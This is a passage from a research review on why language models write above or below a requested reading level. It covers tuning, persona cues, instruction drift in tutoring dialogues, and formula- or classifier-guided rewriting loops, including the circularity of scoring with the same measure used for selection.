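- High accuracy on one group may reflect a habit of guessing. A model that answered "middle school" every time would be right about every middle-school text and wrong about all the others.
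- The errors point in the wrong direction. If college text looks like high-school text to a model, it would have to write something even harder before the result looked like college text. A model that relied on this judgement would overshoot, but these four models wrote below the requested level.

Qiu and colleagues treat the recognition errors as mirroring the shortfall in the models' writing. The last point makes that unlikely if the models were checking their text against their own sense of its level. A better explanation is that these models only loosely connect labels such as "college level" with the word and sentence lengths that the formula counts. This would explain misses in both directions better than the reward-model explanation does. But the evidence is a correlation in four open models, and nobody has tested whether improving a model's recognition of reading levels also improves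 its writing.

### Answer habits that break easily

Tuned models tend to answer with an opening phrase, a heading, and numbered points. When an instruction disturbs this form, the reader may lose more than the instruction appears to rule out. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *One Token Away from Collapse* with deliberately trivial rules, such as "Do not use any commas in your response."

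They combined 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with eight rules that banned punctuation marks, lists or common words. A judge compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one and rated both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. All seven tuned models did worse under the rules, with average losses from 17% to 48% when GPT-4o was the judge. The researchers also tested the base versions of three of them:

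| Model | No commas | No "the" | Average of all eight rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, tuned | −24% | −20% | −17% |
| Mistral 7B, base | −8% | −24% | −11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | −31% | −24% | −26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −18% | −23% | −8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | −71% | −51% | −48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | −2% | +5% | +7% |

Ten people with scientific training, who didn't know which answer was which, gave ratings similar to the judge's, so the loss was real and not just an effect of the judge's preference for long answers. They also found the restricted answers 9% to 32% less readable. In a smaller check, the restricted answers included only about half of the facts in the unrestricted ones.

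The models wrote fuller answers under the same rule when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer. Llama's rewrites kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to answer and follow the rule at once. For one question about vaccines, Qwen wrote 402 words freely, 55 when told to avoid "the", and 323 when it rewrote its free answer without "the". Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this a failure of planning, because the model can write the fuller answer but doesn't when it gets the rule with the question.

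They conclude that tuning introduces the weakness. The contrast between the base and tuned versions is striking for Qwen, but the evidence is weaker for Llama and Mistral, where banning "the" hurt the base versions about as much as the tuned ones. Tuned models' scores also had more room to fall, since tuned Llama's unrestricted answers averaged 8.9 and base Llama's averaged 6.4.

The researchers also predicted the length of an answer from the model's internal state before it had written a word. In five tuned models, these predictions explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length. If bans make answers much shorter, the method could succeed simply by detecting whether the prompt contained one, so its success isn't direct evidence that the model had planned a length. This would also explain why the method worked best on the models whose answers shrank most.

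One of the team's more realistic tests told models to "Use simple, everyday words and short sentences." Comprehensiveness fell by 33% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, whose average answer shrank from 436 words to 145. Some of that loss is what the user requested, because the instruction also banned technical jargon. A rule against openers such as "Certainly!" is a cleaner test because it restricts only the first words, yet it still cut Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113.

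These experiments suggest why a request for simple language often produces an answer with less information. They may also help explain why length changed much more reliably than jargon when Panigrahi and August asked models for five versions of an answer. The models may have responded to "simpler" mainly by writing less, without changing their vocabulary much. None of the experiments measured reading level, so they can't show why a text comes out at grade 9 when the prompt asked for grade 6.

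This loss is easy to overlook. When a judge rated Llama's restricted answers one at a time, the average score fell by only 3.5%, compared with 23% when the same judge compared them side by side with the fuller versions. A patient who asks for a simple answer also gets only one version, so she can't tell what is missing.

### Guesses about the reader

People adjust their language to the person they are talking to, and models similarly adjust theirs to clues in the prompt. A doctor who asks for a sixth-grade leaflet about "streptococcal pharyngitis" is using an expert's vocabulary to request simple text. If the model adjusts to the doctor's language, the leaflet may be too hard for the patients.

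Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such adjustments inside three small tuned models, Gemma 2 in two sizes and Llama 3 8B. They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another that a novice might say. For each set, they averaged the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the novice average from the expert one to get a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to expertise.

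They then changed the activations while the models answered work-related questions from 20 occupations. Pushing the activations towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, measured as the average of the Flesch-Kincaid and Dale-Chall scores, and pushing them away lowered it. The size of the change varied with the occupation. Because the researchers left the prompt alone, this is evidence that the activations causally affect reading level.

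The next step added "For reference, I am a" and an occupation to the question. The model's activations lay further along the expertise direction when the occupation matched the question than when it came from an unrelated field. A developer asking about code therefore registered as more of an expert than a nurse asking the same thing.

Together, these results suggest that stating a relevant occupation makes an answer harder to read. Fuentes and Mueller report this effect directly for the base models, where a relevant occupation always raised the reading level. For the tuned models, the conclusion depends on combining two findings, that the occupation changes the internal state and that changing the internal state changes the text.

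Other personal details affected the tuned models' answers directly. Reading level differed between users who said they were adults and those who said they were children, and between users with and without a college education. Tuning had widened both gaps. In most occupations, users who said they had a high income got harder text than those who said they had a low income. Gender made almost no difference to reading level.

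The direction may not represent expertise alone. It was similar to directions that the researchers built for other traits valued at work, such as adaptability. It might also represent sophisticated language in general, since experts and novices describe themselves differently. A second experiment counts somewhat against that possibility, because it used one-word answers, which leave no room for style. When the smaller Gemma model had to answer yes or no to hiring each job applicant, pushing it towards expertise raised the hiring rate from about 50% to 75%.

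No prompt in this study requested a reading level, so it's still unclear how much the reader a model infers matters once a prompt names a grade. Earlier results give conflicting hints, since describing the reader worked well for Sriram and colleagues but had only a small effect for Joshi and colleagues. Fuentes and Mueller also stopped each answer after 100 tokens, so the reading levels they measured describe only the first few sentences.

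Guessing the reader's level from the request could make a leaflet too hard when a specialist requests it, or too easy when the wording sounds like a child's.

### Words that a subject needs

Some long words have to stay. A patient needs the name of her medicine to buy it, and a text about photosynthesis will probably have to mention photosynthesis. The Flesch-Kincaid formula shows how much such words cost. Suppose a text has 12 words per sentence, and its ordinary words average 1.3 syllables. Adding five-syllable terms raises the grade like this:

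| Share of words that are five-syllable terms | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| 3% | 5.7 |
| 5% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 8.8 |

At 10%, the text is almost three grades above sixth grade, even though everything around the terms is very easy. Asking for a simpler style cannot remove words that the reader has to learn. The writer can still lower the share by using "it" or "the disease" after the first mention, or by replacing a term that has an everyday equivalent. The minimum therefore depends on how many terms are necessary and how often they must appear.

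Part of this minimum is also an artefact of the formula. "Penicillin" adds to the grade each time it appears, but most adults know the word. The formula also doesn't measure explanation, so a text that defines a hard word well may score no better than one that leaves it undefined.

The evidence from models is indirect. Medical terms made up 2% to 4% of the words from most of the models Qiu and colleagues tested, although the target was zero. If those terms average four syllables, they raise the reading level by only about 0.5 to 1.25 grades, which is too little to explain answers several grades above the target.

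However, when the researchers trained models to avoid the terms, the answers often lost information. Some of the terms were evidently needed to convey that information, although the training also rewarded a lower reading grade, which could have caused part of the loss.

Necessary terms probably matter most for specialised subjects and low target reading levels. They matter little for questions about sleep or smoking, and they can't make a text too easy.

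### How to tell the causes apart

The experiments support some parts of these explanations better than others. Fuentes and Mueller changed a model's internal state and the reading level changed with it, which is the most direct evidence for any of the five causes. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues showed that small restrictions make answers less complete, but did not show that they move the reading level away from its target. Bharadwaj and colleagues used controlled pairs to show that reward models undervalue plain wording. The evidence that this makes assistants write densely is correlational, because post-training changes many things at once.

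The idea that models can't gauge reading level also rests on correlation, and the direction of their errors in recognizing a text's level doesn't fit it well. Under the readability formula, long words make a text score as harder even when they are necessary, but it is unknown how often this determines whether a text hits the requested level.

A single experiment could compare all five. Researchers would ask one open model for texts at grades 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 on both everyday and technical subjects. They would then repeat the requests with one change at a time:

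| Possible cause | Change | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for dense writing | Repeat the preference training with a reward model corrected for jargon | Texts become easier at every requested grade |
| No gauge | Give the model the grade of its text so far after every sentence | Misses shrink in both directions |
| Fragile answer habits | Have the model answer freely first, then simplify the answer | Missing information returns |
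| Guess about the reader | Change the user's stated occupation but keep the requested grade | The reading level changes anyway |
| Necessary long words | Replace technical terms with a one-syllable placeholder before running the formula | Misses disappear at low grades, but only for technical subjects |

The researchers would need to measure completeness as well as reading level, because a model can reach a low reading grade by leaving out whatever is hard to explain. They should also test some of the changes together, since a running grade, for example, might help only when the model has already written a full answer. Only the corrected reward model requires training the assistant again, so a small team could run the other four tests on an existing model.

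## How the requested level slips during a conversation

A model can get the reading level right in its first reply and then drift from it in later ones. Researchers have studied this drift most closely in language tutoring, where a beginner needs simple sentences for a whole lesson. Most of the direct evidence comes from older models and small experiments.

### Why a conversation is harder than one answer

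To write each reply, a chat model processes the whole conversation again, and a request for a sixth-grade level is part of that text rather than a stored setting. Suppose the patient with strep throat opens with a 20-word message, and six of those words make the request. Leaving aside any system prompt, the request is 30% of the input. After ten replies of 150 words each, it is less than 0.5%. In a very long conversation it may disappear, because a model can process only a limited amount of text (its context window) and some systems drop the oldest messages to make room.

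The model's earlier replies also serve as examples for its next one. If the third reply slips to an eighth-grade reading level, the fourth continues a conversation that already contains eighth-grade text, so small errors can build up.

The user's writing can also change the level over a conversation, as it can in a single answer. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that open models' replies nearly always matched the style of the preceding conversation more closely than chance, and often more closely than people's replies did. A patient who keeps pasting in phrases from her test results could therefore raise the reading level of later answers.

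### A Spanish tutor at three levels

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, tracked difficulty turn by turn in dialogues generated by four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's system prompt described a learner at A1, B1 or C1 and told the tutor to limit its grammar and vocabulary to that level. The student's prompt named no level. The student opened every dialogue with "Hola", and each dialogue ran for nine turns. Each model produced 30 dialogues per level, for a total of 360.

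They scored the tutor's messages with three Spanish readability formulas, two of them adapted from Flesch Reading Ease. They also measured message length, the distance between grammatically linked words, and how predictable the text was to another language model. The table shows averages over whole dialogues. Higher scores on the Fernández Huerta formula mean easier text.

| Model | Fernández Huerta score at A1 | At B1 | At C1 | Tokens per message at A1 | At C1 |
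|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 88.2 | 80.2 | 115 | 238 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.3 | 93.0 | 80.5 | 93 | 256 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 | 163 | 251 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.5 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 100 | 266 |

The prompt clearly had an effect, since every model wrote its easiest and shortest messages at A1. But as the dialogues went on, the messages generally became harder and the gap between the levels narrowed. Messages also grew longer at all three levels, and their lengths converged. The pattern was less clear for sentence structure, where only Llama and Qwen showed it.

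Conversations normally get somewhat harder as they move from greetings to real topics. The narrowing gap between levels is better evidence of drift, because it means the requested level made less difference over time. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this "alignment drift" and describe it as a return to unconstrained behaviour. However, they ran no dialogues without a requested level, so they couldn't check whether the tutors were returning to their default style. Their statistical tests compared the levels across whole dialogues and didn't include the turn number, so the evidence for the narrowing comes from the plotted curves.

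The drift was a problem mainly for beginners, and for advanced learners it may have been an improvement. The C1 averages correspond to text for Spanish schoolchildren of about 10 to 12, whereas a C1 learner can understand long and demanding texts. The formulas were not designed for short chat messages, but if they are roughly right, the C1 tutors wrote too simply at first and moved closer to their target as the dialogue became harder.

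The simulated student is the study's main weakness. A real A1 learner writes short sentences with mistakes, which might help keep the tutor's language simple. A model with no instruction about its level can write fluent Spanish from the first turn and lead the tutor to use more advanced language. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan didn't analyse the student's messages, though they expect human students would make no substantial difference.

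Giving the simulated student a level might not be enough to stop it from slipping. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) gave models student profiles to imitate in two learning environments. Real students' behaviour matched their profiles more closely as a session went on, but when a model chose each action separately, its match stopped improving or got worse. Planning several actions at a time largely fixed the problem.

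### What beginners in Japanese understood

*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) tested a much larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, in conversations with real learners. Six students of Japanese at the University of Pennsylvania, most of them at about A1 or A2, each had four spoken conversations of six turns. After each reply, they read a transcript, highlighted anything they didn't understand, and said whether they had understood the overall meaning.

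The four conversations used different ways of controlling difficulty:

- A basic prompt described the student's level in a few words, such as "absolute beginner".
- A detailed prompt added a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the student knew.
- In the third version, the model wrote five replies and a program chose the one with the fewest words above the student's level.
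- The fourth version used FUDGE, a method that controls the text during generation.

FUDGE adds a small classifier to the language model. Before each token, the classifier looks at the 50 most likely candidates and estimates whether each would lead to a sentence at the right level. The program then combines two scores for each candidate:

Combined score = λ × classifier's score + (1 − λ) × language model's score

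The classifier has no influence when λ is 0. Jin and colleagues used 0.8 with the students because the model's Japanese became much less fluent above 0.9.

| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Naturalness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.7 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.5 |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.5 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.3 |

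Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise from 39.4% to 83.3%, but that compares FUDGE with the weakest prompt. Against the detailed prompt, the gain was 25 percentage points, or nine more replies out of 36. That would still matter a lot to beginners, who can lose track of a conversation after one reply they don't understand.

The prompted versions also drifted towards harder Japanese over the six turns, while FUDGE stayed steady. The learners were human, so the use of simulated students can't fully explain drift. But each method had only six conversations, so one reply could change a turn's result by about 17 percentage points.

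In a larger automatic test, FUDGE's advantage was smaller. Jin and colleagues simulated 75 dialogues for each method, covering every combination of five student levels and five tutor levels. At the setting used with the students, FUDGE reduced the share of words above the target level from 15.7% to 13.3%. The simulated task was harder, since a tutor might have to discuss regenerative medicine in beginner's Japanese.

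The learners' ratings also raise doubts about using readability formulas for conversation. A Japanese readability score had almost no correlation with whether a learner understood a reply (−0.17), while the share of highlighted words correlated strongly (0.78). The stronger correlation is partly a result of the study's design, because the same learners highlighted the words and judged the replies.

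### Eleven dials for difficulty

A label such as "A2" doesn't specify the grammar, vocabulary or length a text should have. *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the label with numerical targets for 11 features. Four are readability formulas, five describe sentence structure and length, and two measure the share of a text's words that appear on lists from school English textbooks.

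Their index, Dilaprix, is the average of the same 11 features, each rescaled so that 0 is about as easy as textbook dialogue gets and 1 is about as hard as it gets. "Thank you for coming, Lily. Do you like meat?" scores 0.08. A version that asks whether Lily has "an affinity for meat", after a long, flowery introduction, scores 0.81. Three experts compared 100 such utterances in pairs, and their combined ranking correlated with Dilaprix at 0.95.

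To create training data, the researchers had a larger model write six replies to each dialogue, one for each CEFR level, and measured the features of every reply. They then trained two small open models to write a reply from the dialogue and the 11 numbers. The better one, based on Qwen 2.5 7B, had a much wider range than a larger Qwen model prompted with CEFR levels:

| Requested difficulty | Easiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Hardest |
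|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilaprix, prompt with CEFR level | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Dilaprix, model trained on features | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The prompted model barely distinguished A1 from A2. The trained model's replies to the same request also varied about half as much as the prompted model's. Training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a Qwen model trained with CEFR labels instead of numbers did no better than the prompted model. However, Dilaprix consists of the same features that the trained model had as targets, so the test favours that model.

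At the easiest setting, 87% of the replies fitted the conversation and completed the assigned task, compared with 95% to 99% at the other settings. Some tasks, such as giving an opinion with a reason and then asking a question, are hard to do in a very short reply.

Dilaprix shows that finer control within a dialogue is possible, but not that it lasts, because the researchers scored only one reply per conversation. Their method supplies the targets again at every turn, which might limit drift, though they didn't test this.

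### Models that can repeat an instruction but don't follow it

A model could drift because it no longer has access to the instruction, or because the instruction has too little effect on its reply. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) separated these possibilities in models that converse in speech. They asked each model to keep to one speaking style, such as a sad tone, an Indian accent or a slow pace, and used software to judge the style of each of four replies. Another model played the user.

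The researchers measured how far the share of replies in the right style fell, on average, between the first reply and the next three. In a separate run, they asked the model to state the original instruction before each later reply. The table gives the results for "speak sadly":

| Model | Could state the instruction before the fourth reply | Average fall, in percentage points | Average fall after stating it |
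|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 65.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini Live | 97% | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 55% | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The commercial models could nearly always state the instruction, even after they had stopped following it. Stating it reduced the drift most in GPT-4o mini, but did not eliminate it. Styles close to a model's default, such as a happy tone or a North American accent, drifted less.

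Putting the instruction in the system message made even the first reply worse for most of the models, and the style still faded afterwards. This is surprising because standing instructions usually go in the system message. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which system prompts affected text models more than user prompts did, so the result may be specific to speech.

The study also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In Step-Audio 2 mini, the share of attention on the instruction fell from about 8% in the first reply to about 0.6% in the fourth. This is consistent with the instruction losing influence, but the share would tend to fall as any conversation grows, so the result doesn't prove that the fall caused the drift.

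The experiment tested speaking style, so it applies to reading level only by analogy. The most closely related finding, from a check of the transcripts, is that when a model's voice stopped sounding angry or sad, its wording often lost the emotion too.

### Do reminders help?

Repeating the instruction often corrects the slip. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven text models a rule to follow throughout a conversation, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and tested whether they still followed it after up to 12 turns. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule. Restating the rule fully corrected about 62% of the failures, including five of GPT-5.4's seven but only about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47.

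A reminder doesn't solve the calibration problem. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) placed the requested CEFR level immediately before each reply, and an early Gemini model still missed it by about 1.3 levels. This task was harder than keeping to one level, because the preceding conversation deliberately mixed levels from A1 to C2.

The researchers then put a label before each of the model's earlier turns, giving the level a classifier had assigned it. The typical error fell to about 0.9 of a level, and to about 0.7 when they also added four labelled sample conversations. This supports the idea that earlier turns act as examples, since labelling them changed the next reply. But the same classifier also scored the results, so part of the gain may be better agreement with that classifier.

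Reminders also take up space in the context window. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), repeating the system prompt preserved a pessimistic style but filled a limited context window by turn 23. Without repetition, the style collapsed at turn 36, when the instruction dropped out of the window. Editing the model's weights preserved the style without using any of that space. Repeating a short request such as "sixth-grade level" would use little of it.

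An automatic reminder can also become outdated. When users in Zhu and Yuan's tests changed a rule but the reminder still contained the old one, models followed the old rule in 74% of cases. A patient who starts with simple explanations and later asks for the technical details could keep getting sixth-grade explanations.

Someone using an ordinary chatbot can restate the level with each important question, which takes little effort. Doing so is more likely to keep the level from slipping gradually than to correct it if the model's answers were at the wrong level from the start.

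### Drift in the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published turn-by-turn reading levels for the large models of 2026. *DischargeBench* (2026) comes close, with average levels for simulated conversations between models and patients leaving hospital. GPT-5.5's messages averaged grade 8.5 and GPT-5.4 mini's 10.6, both above the target of grades 6 to 8 for patient education. These averages don't show whether the level drifted, since a conversation that stays at grade 8.5 could have the same average as one that climbs from 6 to 11.

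In tests of other instructions, Zhu and Yuan found little change between turns 3 and 12 in most of their seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average share of successful replies across all seven was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse throughout and accounted for most of the failures. The results for role and persona rules, the category closest to register, are hard to use because the paper gives two different averages for them, 89.7% and 95.2%.

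*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found more drift in longer conversations. It collected rules that real users had given chatbots and tested them over 50 turns on ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When models had a single rule to follow from the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average. Gemini did best, with falls of up to 12% in the easier tests. Replacing the old rule with a new one restored accuracy to its starting level, but it then tended to fall faster than before. The rules cover style, format and length, and a model judged whether each reply complied, so the scores are limited evidence about reading level specifically.

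Zhu and Yuan's longest test may be the most relevant to reading level. After 50 turns, six models could always state a numerical rule but followed it in only 19 of 24 replies. All five failures involved counting within the reply. A reading grade also depends on counts, but a model that has learned what simple text sounds like might keep to a reading level better than to an exact number.

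## Checking and rewriting text until it meets the target

Software can measure the reading level of each draft, then either ask the model for changes or choose a better draft. This adds a check that repeating the request doesn't provide. Such systems reach the requested level, as measured, far more often than single prompts do. However, the same measure is often used both to guide the rewriting and to score the result, so the success may be smaller than it looks.

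### A loop that edits by formula

Zhou and colleagues built a loop around the kind of prompting that had met the target in only 21% to 32% of their texts. The language model writes and edits, and ordinary code makes all the decisions:

1. The model writes a passage. Models tended to write too little, especially at easy levels, so the prompt asks for up to 40% more words than the user wants.
2. The code calculates the average of the same four formulas that scored the single-prompt texts, and compares it with the band for the requested level.
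3. If the average is outside the band, the code asks the model to replace words, restructure sentences or do both.
4. The code checks how many of the original names, numbers and keywords are still there. It discards the edit if too many are missing, or if the text is no closer to the middle of the band, and tries another kind of edit.
5. The loop stops when the text is inside the band, or after five rounds.

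Here is how an invented passage might go through the loop with a target of grades 8 to 10:

- **Start:** "Northfield Clinic treated forty children for strep throat last winter. The doctors prescribed ten days of penicillin because discontinuing the medication early can produce heart complications."
- **Round 1, easier words:** "Northfield Clinic treated forty children for strep throat last winter. The doctors gave them penicillin for ten days because stopping the medicine early can damage the heart."
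- **Round 2, shorter sentences:** "Northfield Clinic treated forty children for strep throat last winter. The doctors gave them penicillin for ten days. Stopping the medicine early can damage the heart."

| | Flesch-Kincaid | ARI | Coleman-Liau | Gunning Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.2 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Round 1 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Round 2 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

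The loop accepts the last version, although the second edit removed "because" and with it the stated reason for taking all ten days of pills. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale alone, the accepted text reads at about a sixth-grade level, below the requested band.

The content check in step 4 is a weighted score:

Content score = 0.45 × share of names kept + 0.35 × share of numbers kept + 0.20 × share of keywords kept

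An edit must score at least 0.72 to pass, or 0.85 for some small changes. Removing the clinic's name, the only name in the passage, would lower the score to 0.55, so the code would discard that edit. But changing "forty children" to "children" removes one of the two numbers and still scores 0.825, above the general threshold. An edit that removed every keyword could still score 0.80.

Zhou and colleagues ran the loop 240 times, 80 times with each of three models:

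| Model | Texts inside the band | Average rounds | Tokens per accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.5% | 1.78 | 19,605 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98.8% | 1.74 | 15,949 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.0% | 1.68 | 8,754 |

The average content score was 0.92 or 0.93, well above the threshold. The loop was least precise at the extremes. At the easiest level, where the band is only two grades wide, the final texts averaged 0.66 to 1.02 grades above the middle of the band. This may be partly because the loop stops as soon as a text that started too hard drops below the band's upper edge.

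Part of the rise from 21–32% to 92.5–98.8% may come from a difference in starting point rather than from the loop. In the single-prompt test, the models wrote new passages from a topic. The 240 runs started from passages that the system had already generated, and a passage that happened to be near its target would need little editing. The choice of models doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-5 mini and Grok took part in both tests and improved greatly.

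The loop also gave the model more chances to get the level right. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 31.6% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 85% of the time, even without editing. In practice, retries would probably do worse, because the misses were systematic, and a model that has just written ten grades above the target is likely to do so again.

### Twenty teams and 200 rewrites

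TSAR 2025, the competition that Alva-Manchego and colleagues organised, allows more direct comparisons because every team had the same texts. Twenty teams entered a total of 48 systems. Each system rewrote 100 English texts at B2 or C1 level from the British Council's website for learners, once for A2 and once for B1.

Half of a system's ranking depended on its root mean square error in CEFR levels, measured with the organisers' classifier. The other half depended on how similar in meaning the rewrite was to a teacher's version and, with less weight, to the original. A model called MeaningBERT measured both similarities.

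Miyata, Horiguchi and colleagues (2025), in *EhiMeNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, describe the winning system. It produced many drafts of each text with four prompts. The first specified a text one level simpler than the original, and the second described what learners at a given CEFR level can understand. The third named a school grade from 10 down to 1, and the fourth listed edits such as splitting sentences. The system used the organisers' classifier to keep the drafts closest to the target level, then chose the one most similar in meaning to the original.

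The organisers report six models and up to 120 drafts per text, but Miyata and colleagues describe using five models, one of them in two reasoning settings. They had dropped a Llama model after a trial. They ran each prompt 20 times per model, which implies 480 drafts per text. More than half of the 200 winning drafts came from the prompt for text one level simpler, even though it included no explanation of the levels.

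The second-placed team used smaller models. Hayakawa, Khallaf and colleagues (2025), in *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, generated up to 160 drafts per text and also filtered them with the official classifier. From the drafts that passed, they picked the one most similar on average to the others, on the theory that an outlier is more likely to be a bad rewrite.

Other teams revised a single draft. Shimada, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *HIT-YOU at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, had the classifier grade GPT-5's draft, told the model whether the draft was too complex or too simple, and repeated this up to five times. They also entered a system that chose among 48 drafts from four models. Wu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Know-AI at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, ran a similar loop with GPT-4o, using Flesch Reading Ease to estimate the CEFR level in one version and a classifier in the other.

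| System | Method | Level error | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyata and colleagues | Choose among drafts from five models | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Hayakawa and colleagues | Choose among up to 160 drafts | 0.000 | 0.856 |
| Shimada and colleagues | Choose among 48 drafts | 0.158 | 0.852 |
| Shimada and colleagues | Revise one draft | 0.245 | 0.822 |
| Wu and colleagues | Revise one draft, guided by Reading Ease | 0.659 | 0.801 |
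| Wu and colleagues | Revise one draft, guided by a classifier | 0.700 | 0.821 |
| SQUREL team | Replace difficult words | 1.153 | 0.979 |
| HOPE team | Rules plus an older model, T5 | 1.600 | 0.841 |

The system that only replaced words scored highest of all 48 systems on similarity to the original text, evidently because it changed so little. A high similarity score is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the text became easier to read.

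Shimada and colleagues make a cleaner comparison than Zhou and colleagues because they used the same model and texts with and without the feedback loop. GPT-5's error fell from 0.620 with one prompt to 0.245 with feedback. Of the 200 rewrites, 129 were at the right level immediately, 54 reached it after revision, and 17 never did.

Simplifying in several small steps doesn't guarantee the right level either. In *OUNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, Huynh and Cao (2025) found that results depended heavily on the gap between the original level and the target, so they used several rounds of simplification. Their two entries still had level errors of 0.71 and 0.76.

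### The measure that chooses is also the judge

The two best systems in the competition scored a perfect 0.000 partly because they used the official classifier to choose their texts. This is circular, since a draft that the classifier labels A2 when choosing will also be A2 when the same classifier scores it. Even a fairly accurate classifier can't prevent the problem if a system has enough drafts. Suppose a system can write only B1 text, and the classifier mistakes one B1 text in 20 for A2. With 120 independent drafts, the chance that at least one gets the A2 label is:

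1 − 0.95¹²⁰ = 99.8%

The system would look almost perfect at writing A2 text without being able to write any. Real systems do better, but we can't tell from their scores how much of the success comes from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

The classifier put only 61% to 65% of the teachers' own rewrites at the level the teacher was aiming for, with an error of about 0.6. GPT-5 did about as well by this measure with a single prompt. A score of 0.000 therefore means closer agreement with the classifier than English teachers achieved. It isn't evidence that the winning systems write better for learners.

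Layout alone can change the level a text is scored at. When Shimada and colleagues removed the line breaks from their chosen texts and scored them again, the error rose from 0.12 to 0.26 for one system and from 0.07 to 0.19 for another. If every miss was by one level, the number of texts scored at the wrong level rose from 3 to 13 for the first system and from 1 to 7 for the second.

The difference between the two revision loops' results is also consistent with circular scoring. Shimada and colleagues used all three models in the official classifier for feedback and finished with an error of 0.245, while Wu and colleagues used only one of the three and finished with an error of 0.700. GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4o, so the choice of classifier may explain only part of the gap.

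Zhou and colleagues have the same problem with formulas. Their loop edits a text until the average grade is inside the band, and they count that as success. They acknowledge that their hit rates are "close to tautological" as claims about difficulty. The results do show that the loop can control the average, since it could have failed and sometimes did. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the organisers of TSAR tested whether readers would find the texts easier. The organisers wanted experts to review the rewrites but lacked the time and money.

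Text can also meet the target level on an automatic measure and still be poorly written. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model hit the requested level 87% of the time by the paper's own automatic measure. Human raters scored the fluency of the model's B1 texts at about 4.9, but its A1 texts at only 3.1 to 3.3.

### The right level with the wrong meaning

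Counting names and numbers doesn't show whether a sentence is still true. Zhou and colleagues point out that their check would pass a text in which "increased by 20 percent" had become "decreased by 20 percent", because the number is still there. In the clinic example, a model could keep every name, number and keyword but write that stopping the medicine early "can protect the heart". That error would be dangerous for a patient, and the readability formulas wouldn't detect it either.

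Similarity scores are meant to catch changes in meaning, but they can mislead. Hayakawa and colleagues had a linguist review 20 drafts of one A2 text, a profile of a crime writer. The classifier had accepted all 20 as A2. The draft with the second-highest similarity to the original said that the writer talks on "quiet TV programs", when the original said that she herself is no longer quiet. The draft most similar to the teacher's version had changed details about the writer's award and her stories, while the linguist's favourite was among the least similar to that version. One text is a small sample, but it shows that selecting by similarity can miss the best rewrite.

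Repeated revision probably makes such losses more likely. When the loop by Shimada and colleagues gave feedback only about level, the similarity to the original fell from 0.85 to 0.79 for the texts that needed revision.

Bhojwani, Kain and Xu (2026) report a similar trade-off in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o*. They asked GPT-4o to summarise 2,000 news articles for readers with dyslexia and to revise any summary that scored below 90 on Flesch Reading Ease. About 650 summaries reached 90 on the first attempt, and most of the others did so within four attempts.

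Summaries that took three or four attempts tended to have lower combined scores for readability and meaning, so Bhojwani and colleagues recommend stopping after two. But the articles that needed more attempts may have been harder to summarise. A fairer test would compare the second, third and fourth versions of the same summary. No one with dyslexia read any of the summaries.

### What repeated rewriting costs

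A 600-word passage is roughly 800 tokens long. In the loop by Zhou and colleagues, even the model that used the fewest tokens needed about eleven times that length for each accepted text, including the prompts and the edits that the code discarded.

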